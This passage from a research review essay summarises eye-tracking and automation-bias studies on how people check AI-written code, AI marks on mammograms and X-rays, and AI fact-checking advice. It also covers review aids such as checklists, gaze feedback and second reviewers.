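| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 257 s | 252 s |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Fixes accepted | 56% | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Only the two differences in time between high and low priority were statistically significant. Students also looked more at the relevant tests when a fix was high priority, and more at the relevant code when the author was senior. They spent more time on high-priority fixes but were not reliably more accurate, though the study was too small to rule out a gain. If each priority level applied to about half of the 222 reviews, the true difference in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse to 19 points better.

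About two-thirds of participants said in the survey that urgency did not affect whether they accepted or rejected a fix, and about 60% said the same of the author's expertise. Yabesi and colleagues say that participants failed to recognise how much these cues influenced them. But neither cue significantly changed how many fixes people accepted, so those answers may have been right. The cues mainly influenced where and how long people looked, which the survey did not cover.

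Professional programmers may care more about rank than students do. Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code each. The researchers varied whether the author appeared junior or very senior, and whether a note said the author had used AI. Engineers rated the same code as worse, and its author as less competent, when the author appeared junior. The note about AI had no detectable effect on these ratings. Neither label changed how many comments the engineers wrote.

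Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated authors who used it as less competent. Familiarity with AI could therefore explain why the Microsoft engineers showed no such bias. Some may also have missed the AI note, which was part of a short message describing the change. About 12% of comments on code with the note mentioned AI, compared with 3% of comments on code without it.

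### Glancing at suggestions while programming

People check AI code very differently when it appears as a suggestion while they type. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student programmers who were using a suggestion tool. The programmers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for an average of 0.9 seconds and used fewer than a quarter of them, or at most about one in eight of all suggestions.

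A suggestion that nobody looks at is usually harmless, because it stays out of the program unless the programmer accepts it. In a review, approved code goes into the program whether or not the reviewer has read every line. The 0.9-second average also comes mostly from suggestions people did not use. It allows only about four fixations, so if people look at the suggestions they accept for a similar time, they can't be checking more than a very short piece of code.

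An earlier experiment suggests that programmers may look less at AI code when they are writing with a tool. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) compared people working with Copilot and people working with a human partner. Participants viewed code for an average of 585 milliseconds in the Copilot condition, and 664 or 696 milliseconds in the human condition, depending on whether they were guiding the partner or typing.

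This result appears to conflict with those of Khojah and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Al Madi studied people who were writing a program, and the code itself differed between conditions. Khojah and colleagues asked people to review code and changed only the label. Someone trying to finish a program may welcome a plausible suggestion, while a reviewer's job is to look for problems.

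### What a label can be expected to do

A label is most likely to add viewing time when it covers only part of the material and the reviewer is free to spend longer on that part. Both conditions held in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues. Huang and colleagues allowed too little time for a large increase, while Bertram and colleagues labelled whole fixes and tested only ten people. In a long review with a deadline, extra time on labelled code might leave less time for the rest. A human programmer's mistake could then be easier to miss, though none of these studies tested that.

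Reviewers who spend longer looking at code don't necessarily make better decisions about it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Khojah and colleagues found that viewing time also increased most for complex code, so the extra looking may not be enough to make up for the difficulty.

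Tang's participants fixed more bugs when they knew the code came from AI, but they could run it and had to make it work. Singh's participants only had to accept or reject a change. A label may therefore help more when reviewers can act on their suspicion by testing the code, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Programmers say they hold AI code to a higher standard. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Labels affected decisions only weakly in the experiments, so these answers are better evidence of programmers' intentions than of their behavior.

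*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 text on running AI coding systems, warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. It recommends measuring what reviewers do and how well they repair code, not just how much of the code is labelled. If an AI wrote the whole program, a label can't direct reviewers to any particular part of it, whereas a tool that marks suspected errors can. The prompt could still be useful, because it differs for each change and gives reviewers something to check the code against.

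## What happens when an AI tool marks the suspected errors

A tool that marks suspected errors can direct a reviewer to one line or one spot, which a provenance label on a whole program can't do. The mark may be a box on an X-ray, a suspicion score or a comment on a line of code. It should prevent some search errors by prompting the reviewer to look at a place they would have skipped. But checking marked places can leave less time for the rest, and the reviewer may infer that unmarked material is sound.

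Suppose a program contains 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone finds 60 of them. With an AI tool, the reviewer finds 80% of the errors the tool marks but only 40% of the rest.

| Errors the tool marks | Found among marked errors | Found among unmarked errors | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| 70 | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 24 | 28 | 52 |

If the tool raises detection of the errors it marks by g percentage points and lowers detection of those it leaves unmarked by l points, it helps overall when it marks more than l / (g + l) of the errors, which is half of them in this example. l may also depend on the tool's accuracy. A reviewer who has seen the tool get hundreds of files right has more reason to stop checking the parts it leaves unmarked, so the errors a better tool misses could be harder to catch.

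### Marks on mammograms

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions. They read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
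|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy cases correctly passed | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. So radiologists put about 3% of such pairs in the wrong order with AI and 7% without it. With AI, they also found cancer in 50 more of the 900 readings of cancer cases, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

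As expected, the radiologists using the AI looked longer at lesions and covered less of the breast, in about the same total time. They didn't look at the lesions any sooner. This suggests that the AI mainly helped them judge what they were looking at, and so prevented recognition and decision errors more than search errors.

In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers suggested that low scores reassured radiologists and high scores prompted them to look again. Gommers considered the risk from wrong AI information relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. But the averages combine cancers the AI marked with any it missed, so they can't show how well radiologists did when a low score was falsely reassuring.

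### Cancers the AI left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose cases to test that in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI had marked 26 of the cancers, missed 14, and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

Readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If that 32-point loss applied to all 14 of these cancers, each reader would miss about 4.5 more of them. To offset this, readers would need to gain about 17 points on the 26 cancers the AI had marked. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the net effect should be better in ordinary screening.

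The change in eye movements was much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attributed the missed cancers to reduced search effort. One fewer fixation seems too small a change to explain such a large loss, and readers may also have judged what they saw differently. The total number of fixations doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer.

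Readers correctly passed 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI, so they were evidently not just obeying it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious in it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured readers about places they would otherwise have reported.

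Readers may have become less willing to report anything in the second round, which would also explain why they found fewer of the missed cancers and passed more of the healthy cases. Because everyone read without AI first, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second round.

Larger trials suggest that the benefits can outweigh the losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that assigned more than 105,000 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If readers had missed many more of the cancers the AI left unmarked, more women should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rates of these diagnoses were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be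 due to chance. The trial tested a whole screening procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the marks.

Readers can also dismiss a correct mark. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists acting as second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 screening observations, including 13 that an AI acting as first reader had flagged.

### Boxes that were wrong on purpose

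In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The researchers chose which nodules to leave unboxed and where to put false boxes, but the radiologists believed the boxes came from an AI and knew its stated accuracy was 80%. The table gives the number of X-rays each radiologist read correctly without and with boxes, calculated from the published percentages.

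| Type of X-ray | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with a box on it | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodule with no box on it | 24 | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| No nodule, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No nodule, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

The trade-off was most extreme for Radiologist 2, who found 16 more of the boxed nodules with the boxes shown than without them, but 14 fewer of the unboxed ones, a net gain of two. The other two readers found more of the boxed nodules without finding fewer of the unboxed ones. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on correctly boxed X-rays, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others. Averaging the three readers' results would hide that Radiologist 2 had almost stopped making independent judgements.

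Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for X-rays with a correct box. With the boxes, readers reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, whereas the radiologists studied by Gommers and colleagues covered less of the breast.

The two results may not conflict. Half of the women in the mammogram study had no cancer, and a low score on a healthy case could have led radiologists to stop searching early. Matsumoto's figures include only X-rays on which the box gave readers something to investigate. Matsumoto's readers always saw the boxes in the first session, when they may have worked more slowly because the task was new. That could explain some of the extra coverage, but it hardly explains why Radiologist 2 missed 22 of the 24 unboxed nodules.

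### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The best-known measurement of it in radiology comes from a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing grades that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

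In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested real software that marks aneurysms, or bulges in artery walls. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, and ten of the scans contained a false mark. The next table compares the two experiments by the readers' experience. For the aneurysm study, it shows how often readers were certain that a falsely marked artery was normal.

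| Experience | Dratsch: correct grade, right suggestion | Dratsch: correct grade, wrong suggestion | Kim: certain it was normal, without AI | Kim: certain it was normal, with false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got fewer than half of the grades right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Comparing this with their accuracy when the suggestion was right overstates the harm of using AI, however, because the correct suggestions may have helped them with some grades they would otherwise have got wrong. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

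The aneurysm study found no effect of the false marks on specialists, possibly because a mark on an artery is easier to check than a suggested mammogram grade. A specialist who knows what a normal branch looks like can check the mark from the image, whereas checking a grade takes much the same judgement as grading the mammogram from scratch. But each experience group in the aneurysm study had only three people, so the study could have missed a small effect on specialists.

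With the AI, the least experienced readers in that study found all of the aneurysms, up from 69% without it. But they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for places the AI had wrongly marked, compared with nine for the same places without AI. Some readers may recommend a scan without believing the mark. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

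Many readers also assumed the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had raised true or false alarms, so they did not test whether that trust would cause misses like those in the mammogram study by Taib and colleagues.

Training may not prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them could consult a language model that gave seriously wrong advice on three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose model gave unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

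People may follow any confident adviser this way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### When wrong advice did not lower accuracy

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm among people checking facts. The researchers showed 54 people, most aged 18 to 24, claims with supporting evidence and asked whether each was true. Each person judged four claims with no AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice.

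| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With about 216 answers per condition, it is unlikely that wrong advice truly lowered accuracy by more than about four points, so chance can't explain the difference between this result and Dratsch's.

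A more likely explanation is that participants could check the claim and the advice against a short text on screen. They looked at that text more when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, so they evidently noticed that something didn't fit. A radiologist also has the image on screen, but must interpret it before using it to check the AI. The written cases on which trained physicians were misled also required medical knowledge, so having text to read is not enough by itself.

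The two experiments also gave people different reasons to trust the advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, half the advice was wrong, and participants had to say after each piece whether they thought it was correct. Regular users of a reliable tool are more like Dratsch's radiologists, though they may go much longer between errors.

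Correct advice didn't improve accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, so people seem to have relied mainly on the evidence. But both kinds of advice made them more confident. Unearned confidence could lead a reviewer to stop checking sooner, although the experiment didn't test that.

### AI comments on code and research papers

In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiqued AI-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, reported that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also described bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. This is an early sign that a person can filter out an AI's false alarms without losing many of the real errors it finds.

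A controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that AI comments could also narrow a review. In the experiment, 29 developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines containing planted problems. Each of the 72 reviews started with no comments, comments by GPT-4 or a "complete" set that covered every planted problem. The researchers prepared the complete set themselves but presented it as AI-generated.

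| | No comments | GPT-4 comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started with GPT-4's comments barely added to the planted problems it had already found. GPT-4 had found an average of 42% by itself, and developers working alone found about half. If the developers' misses were unrelated to GPT-4's, they might have been expected to find about half of the problems it had missed, bringing the total to about 71%.

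The reviewers reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, while the others GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. One of the serious errors GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

Neither set of comments saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The researchers did not track eye movements, so the lines that developers commented on are only a rough guide to where they looked. Current models find far more bugs than GPT-4 did, which should reduce the losses from unmarked errors. But a tool that is usually right may make people less likely to search beyond its comments.

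In real projects, developers reject many AI review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) analyses 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers responded to. The developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They also rejected comments that were redundant, outside the scope of the change or at odds with what they intended, so the 56.3% is not a false-alarm rate.

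Developers in Tufano's experiment had kept an average of 89% of the problems GPT-4 listed. They could leave a comment in an experimental review without having to act on it, whereas a developer on a real project has to change the code in response. The real developers also knew their projects better, so whoever wrote the code might have rejected some of the comments that Tufano's participants kept.

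An AI comment can also point at the right function for the wrong reason. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with code that broke a professional convention not stated in the code. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. Halfway between 1% and 4%, for instance, it would give 2.5% instead of the 2% the convention requires. In all five runs, the AI reviewer warned that the data might not be in order but said the calculation was correct. A human reviewer who followed that warning could study the faulty function for a long time and still approve it.

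AI critics may be most useful for checking material that people would otherwise never open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the code behind a paper, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. In two comments, the scientist reported using another AI, Claude Code, to check whether a criticism was valid. That may be a sensible way to test a claim about code, but it depends on whether the second AI can be trusted.

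Testing an AI on bugs that people have already missed gives a better idea of what it adds. In a comment on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, a reader reported that Google's review tool Sashiko caught about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed. Another reader objected that the test gave little information about false alarms. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of code described here counted both the bugs that people found with AI help and the false alarms they passed along.

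### Showing the marks at once or after a first reading

Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Reviewers would then search the whole program without knowing where the AI had found problems. In their experiment, developers might then have found closer to 71% of the planted problems than 50%, if they kept the AI's correct comments. Reviews would take longer, because reviewers would have to check the AI's comments after completing a full review of their own.

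Reviewers can work faster when they see the AI's marks first. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the marks before the original scan, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Saving time this way is attractive when AI systems write code faster than people can read it, but the radiologists may have saved some of that time by searching less.

Wrong advice can sway people even after they have formed their own opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after bad advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Experts might switch less often if they could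 see their first answer when the advice appeared.

Developers may not like waiting for the AI's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of a review tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version helped them find more bugs, and neither version required them to finish their own review first.

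None of these experiments measured both errors found and false alarms while comparing marks shown immediately with the same marks shown after an unaided reading. Gommers told RSNA that the team was studying whether AI information should appear immediately or on request. The order may also affect who is blamed for a miss. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports research suggesting that jurors judge a radiologist's responsibility differently depending on whether the radiologist read the images once or twice when using AI.

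A first reading without AI also depends on the reviewer's unaided skill, which could decline. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI marking tool, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall. If the tool caused it, reviewers who work with marks every day may gradually get worse at the independent search that delaying the marks is meant to protect.

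## Changes to the review procedure that have been tested

Reviewers may also catch more errors by changing how they work, without an AI tool to point the errors out. Researchers have tried showing people their own eye movements, giving them checklists, teaching them to explain what they read, adding a second reader and planting errors for them to find. Several of these changes made no difference in experiments, and some versions made people perform worse.

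### Circling the places a reader looked at longest

Radiologists often look for a long time at nodules they fail to report, so Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested in 1990 whether sending them back to those places would correct some decision errors. Krupinski and Borah describe the procedure in an article on eye tracking in radiology. Six doctors training in radiology searched 40 chest X-rays for 15 seconds each. Half contained nodules. Software then circled every place where a doctor's gaze had rested for more than a second in total, and the doctor looked at the X-ray again. In a separate session, the doctors took a second look without circles.

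Residents' performance, on a measure that accounts for both hits and false alarms, rose by 16% when they took a second look with the circles and did not change when they took a second look without them. According to Krupinski and colleagues, the circles increased correct reports by 20% and cut false alarms by 27% compared with the plain second look. Residents who had only lowered their decision threshold would have made more false alarms, so the circles seem to have helped them tell nodules from normal tissue.

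The gaze recordings may not have been essential, because performance rose by 21% when the same group circled likely tumour sites without using anyone's eye movements. Krupinski and colleagues think a circle helps by shutting out the surrounding anatomy, which can look like a tumour. In one of their experiments, residents already knew which area to examine, but only 8% of their fixations fell directly on the tumour without a circle. With a circle, 15% did.

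Shutting out the surroundings has a drawback. In another experiment, four residents saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second and had to report tumours both in a target area and just outside it. They knew in advance where the target area was, but a circle marked it on only some of the X-rays.

| | No circle | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found inside the area | 59% | 81% |
| Tumours found just outside it | 35% | 18% |
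| False alarms inside the area | 44% | 36% |
| False alarms just outside it | 16% | 15% |

The circle roughly halved detection just outside it, much as AI marks can draw attention away from unmarked errors. With more time, readers might have found some of what they missed.

Experienced X-ray readers seem to benefit less from seeing where they looked. In *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, Donovan, Manning and Crawford tested ten people at each of four levels of expertise. Before looking at each X-ray a second time, half of each group saw their own eye movements, shown with larger circles for longer fixations. The other half looked again without this feedback.

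Performance improved by an average of 3.3% with feedback, mainly because of an 8.4% gain among radiography students at the first level of their course. Students at the same level who only took a second look improved by 5.3%. This gain was not statistically significant, but each group had only five students, so much of the benefit of feedback could have come from looking twice. Feedback had no effect on the experts. In an earlier experiment by Donovan and colleagues on finding wrist fractures, a simpler task, experts did worse after seeing their eye movements.

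### Showing readers what they have not searched

Feedback can also show people which areas they have not looked at, to prevent search errors. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) tested this in six experiments with 109 people in total, who looked for a faint coloured shape hidden in a picture. In the first three experiments, people could press a key to see a red tint over the areas they had searched or the areas they had not. Neither version made them faster or more accurate.

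People might have ignored the tint, so in the fourth experiment a grey cover hid each area until they looked at it. Searches took much longer, but accuracy did not improve. In the last two experiments, people gave an answer, saw the ten areas they had viewed the least, and could then change their answer. In the fifth experiment, their score, calculated as hits minus false alarms, was 79% with this feedback and 66% without it. The feedback had no benefit in the sixth experiment, which repeated the fifth with more frequent targets.

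Drew and Williams concluded that the one positive result was probably due to chance. The feedback had highlighted the target's location in only about 8% of the pictures that contained a target, and people did no better on those pictures than on the others.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, by Peltier and Becker, reports four more experiments, in which only 10% of the pictures contained a target. In the first three, students searched crowded scenes for the cartoon character Waldo. In the fourth, they searched for a letter T among Ls, with two kinds of feedback. The table again gives hits minus false alarms.

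| Target and type of feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo: looking at an area removed its grey cover | 50% | 64% |
| Waldo: an area turned grey after the person looked away | 57% | 43% |
| Waldo: areas lost their cover in a fixed order | 49% | 32% |
| Letter T: looking at an area removed its grey cover | 32% | 31% |
| Letter T: an area turned grey after the person looked away | 32% | 29% |

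In the first experiment, people who received feedback searched for 38 seconds instead of 31 before deciding that Waldo was absent. When areas turned grey after people had looked at them, people gave up after 19 seconds instead of 30 and went back to fewer areas. Peltier and Becker suggest that the grey discouraged people from returning to areas they had only partly searched.

A code review tool that collapses each file once the reviewer has opened it could have a similar effect. The reviewer would see that they had opened every file, but might be less likely to return to one they had not fully understood. This is an inference from studies of picture searches.

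### Why the two kinds of feedback gave different results

The circles and the coverage displays target different kinds of misses. Coverage displays show people where they have not looked, which can help only if the target is there and they recognise it when they see it. Kundel's circles sent readers back to places they had already found hard to judge. Krupinski and colleagues reported that readers had looked extensively at about 65% of the tumours they missed, so the circles addressed the larger group of misses.

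The circles also marked a few suspicious places, whereas a coverage display can lead someone to recheck a large area with nothing in it, which experts especially may have skipped for good reason. The tasks differed too, because a faint oval or a letter T is easier to identify than a nodule among ribs and blood vessels.

*The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024) found no lasting benefit from either of two ways of showing students where they had looked. The 78 students were learning to find lung nodules. After each of 16 practice X-rays, one group saw every area they had looked at for at least 0.1 seconds, another saw only the areas they had looked at for at least one second, and a third saw no gaze data. All three groups then took a test without feedback.

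| Feedback during practice | Correct answers on the final test |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Areas searched | 65% |
| Areas of long dwell | 60% |

The differences were too uncertain to show that the displays did harm, but nothing suggested that they helped. The students had already looked at nearly all of the lung tissue, so a display of searched areas could show them little that they had missed. Only four of the 26 students who saw areas of long dwell said they had used the display to think about their decisions.

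The result is compatible with the 1990 experiment. Kok and colleagues tested whether students learned to read later X-rays better, while Kundel's group tested whether circles improved a second reading of the same X-ray. After the feedback, the students could say whether they still thought an answer was correct, but they did not search the X-ray again for a new answer.

### Showing novices where experts looked

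A novice may not know which parts of a large program matter, and an expert's eye movements could point them out. In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded experts' gaze as they worked to understand a program with many files, then showed novices cues based on that gaze inside a code editor. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the cues went through the files in an order closer to the experts'. There were also signs that they needed less time and mental effort.

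The novices had to understand and edit the code, not find errors in it, so the experiment doesn't show that they would catch more bugs. Kuang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that was closer to a review. In it, Cheng and others used other people's gaze to guide 39 participants through six short programs, and found positive effects.

The drawback of this method is that an expert has to read new material, such as a program an AI has just written, before that reading can guide anyone else. The extra work could be worthwhile for training new staff, or for code that many people will later review.

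### Checklists and step-by-step guidance

Checklists can prompt reviewers to look in places they would otherwise skip and to check for problems they were not thinking about. In the experiment with the large breast tumour, radiologists given a list of possible abnormalities missed the tumour far less often than those told only to mark lung nodules. This is the best result for a checklist in radiology, but the list named a breast mass, and a real checklist can't name every possible error.

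Forcing people to search systematically can also do harm. In the experiment that Carmody and colleagues describe, people raised more false alarms and found no more nodules when they viewed X-rays in six sections.

A controlled experiment on code review gave mixed results. Developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed one small change with three defects and two large changes with nine and ten. One group worked without guidance, and another had an 18-item checklist. A third group used software that highlighted one block of code at a time and applied the same items to it. The researchers made sure that at least one item related to each defect, so the checklist suited the code better than most real checklists would.

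The 67 developers in the analysis found few defects with or without guidance. On average, they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% of those in the large ones. On the hardest change, that is about a quarter of one defect per person. The ordinary checklist was associated with better results on that change, and the guided version with better results on the small one. But the researchers made many comparisons and the evidence for these gains was weak, so some could be due to chance.

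Developers who used the guided version took about half an hour longer on average. The guided version was also associated with fewer defects found in one of the large changes, so it may have done some harm. The researchers suspect that strict step-by-step guidance gets in the way when a reviewer needs to move around a complicated change.

About 72% of the developers did not regularly review code, and many gave wrong answers to questions about the code's meaning. A checklist can remind reviewers to check whether a loop stops at the right point, but they still have to understand the loop. Experienced reviewers might therefore benefit more from the same checklist.

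### Explaining each step of a proof

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested self-explanation training by giving mathematics students a short booklet on how to explain a proof to themselves as they read it. In laboratory and classroom experiments, trained students understood later proofs better, and their eye movements became more like those of experts.

This could help with errors that a reader can find only by comparing lines. In the flawed proof about multiples of 3, for example, a student who tried to explain the second line would look for a reason why n itself is a multiple of 3, and would find none in the first line.

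Hodds and colleagues measured how well students understood proofs, so the claim that the training would help people catch errors is an inference. The training would also do little for someone who lacks the necessary knowledge or invents a plausible reason for a false step. The training is brief, but explaining every line of a long proof takes time.

Giving people explanations may not have the same effect as having them produce their own. In another experiment, 21 students studied a proof with recorded commentary and graphics that highlighted the relevant lines, while 28 studied the same proof on paper. The groups scored about the same on a test immediately afterwards. Two weeks later, scores had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 in the commentary group and by 1.3 in the paper group.

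Eye tracking in a follow-up experiment suggested that students given an audio commentary on a proof put less effort into the proof when they were not listening to the commentary. Reviewers who read an AI's explanation of its own code might also do less of the reasoning themselves. However, the experiments tested understanding and memory, not whether students noticed errors.

### Changing how the code appears

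Code review tools can show a change in a split view, with the old and new versions side by side, or in a unified view, with removed and added lines near each other in one column. The layout affects how far a reviewer's eyes must travel to compare the versions.

*An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023) compared the two views while 12 people looked for bugs in two sets of changes. It reports less visual strain with the unified view, but none of the differences it measured were statistically significant. Its suggestion that lower strain could lead people to find more bugs is therefore untested, and 12 people are too few to rule out a useful difference between the views.

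Changing the reading order can shift reviewers' attention without improving the review as a whole. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which people who reviewed the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the main code. This small gain matters most when the tests are an important safeguard.

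A tool that shows which other parts of a program a change could affect may help more, because it points reviewers to comparisons they might not think of. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanam and others in which 11 practitioners and students worked faster and found more bugs with such a tool. Tufano and colleagues also describe a test of game-like features meant to motivate reviewers, in which 183 students each did five reviews. Adding the features to the review tool did not improve review quality.

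### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch any kind of miss, as long as the two people don't miss the same errors. Suppose a program contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer finds 60% of the 40 errors the first one missed, which is 24. Together they find 84 errors and miss 16.

Now suppose that 30 of the errors are invisible to everyone on the team, perhaps because they break a requirement nobody there knows about. Each reviewer still finds 60 errors, all from the other 70. Each therefore misses one in seven of the visible errors, and together they miss only about one in 49.

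| Reviewers | Errors found: independent misses | Errors found: 30 shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 69 |
| 3 | 94 | 70 |

The second reviewer finds 24 more errors in the first case but only about nine more in the second. A third finds about ten more in the first case and one more in the second. If two reviewers missed exactly the same errors, the second would find no additional ones.

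A team can't detect shared blind spots just by comparing what its reviewers found. A common estimate of the total number of errors multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the number of errors they both found. If their misses are independent, the reviewers find the same 36 of the 100 errors, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36, or 100. With the 30 shared blind spots, they find about 51.4 of the same errors on average, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 51.4, or 70. The team would think it had found nearly everything when about 31 errors remained.

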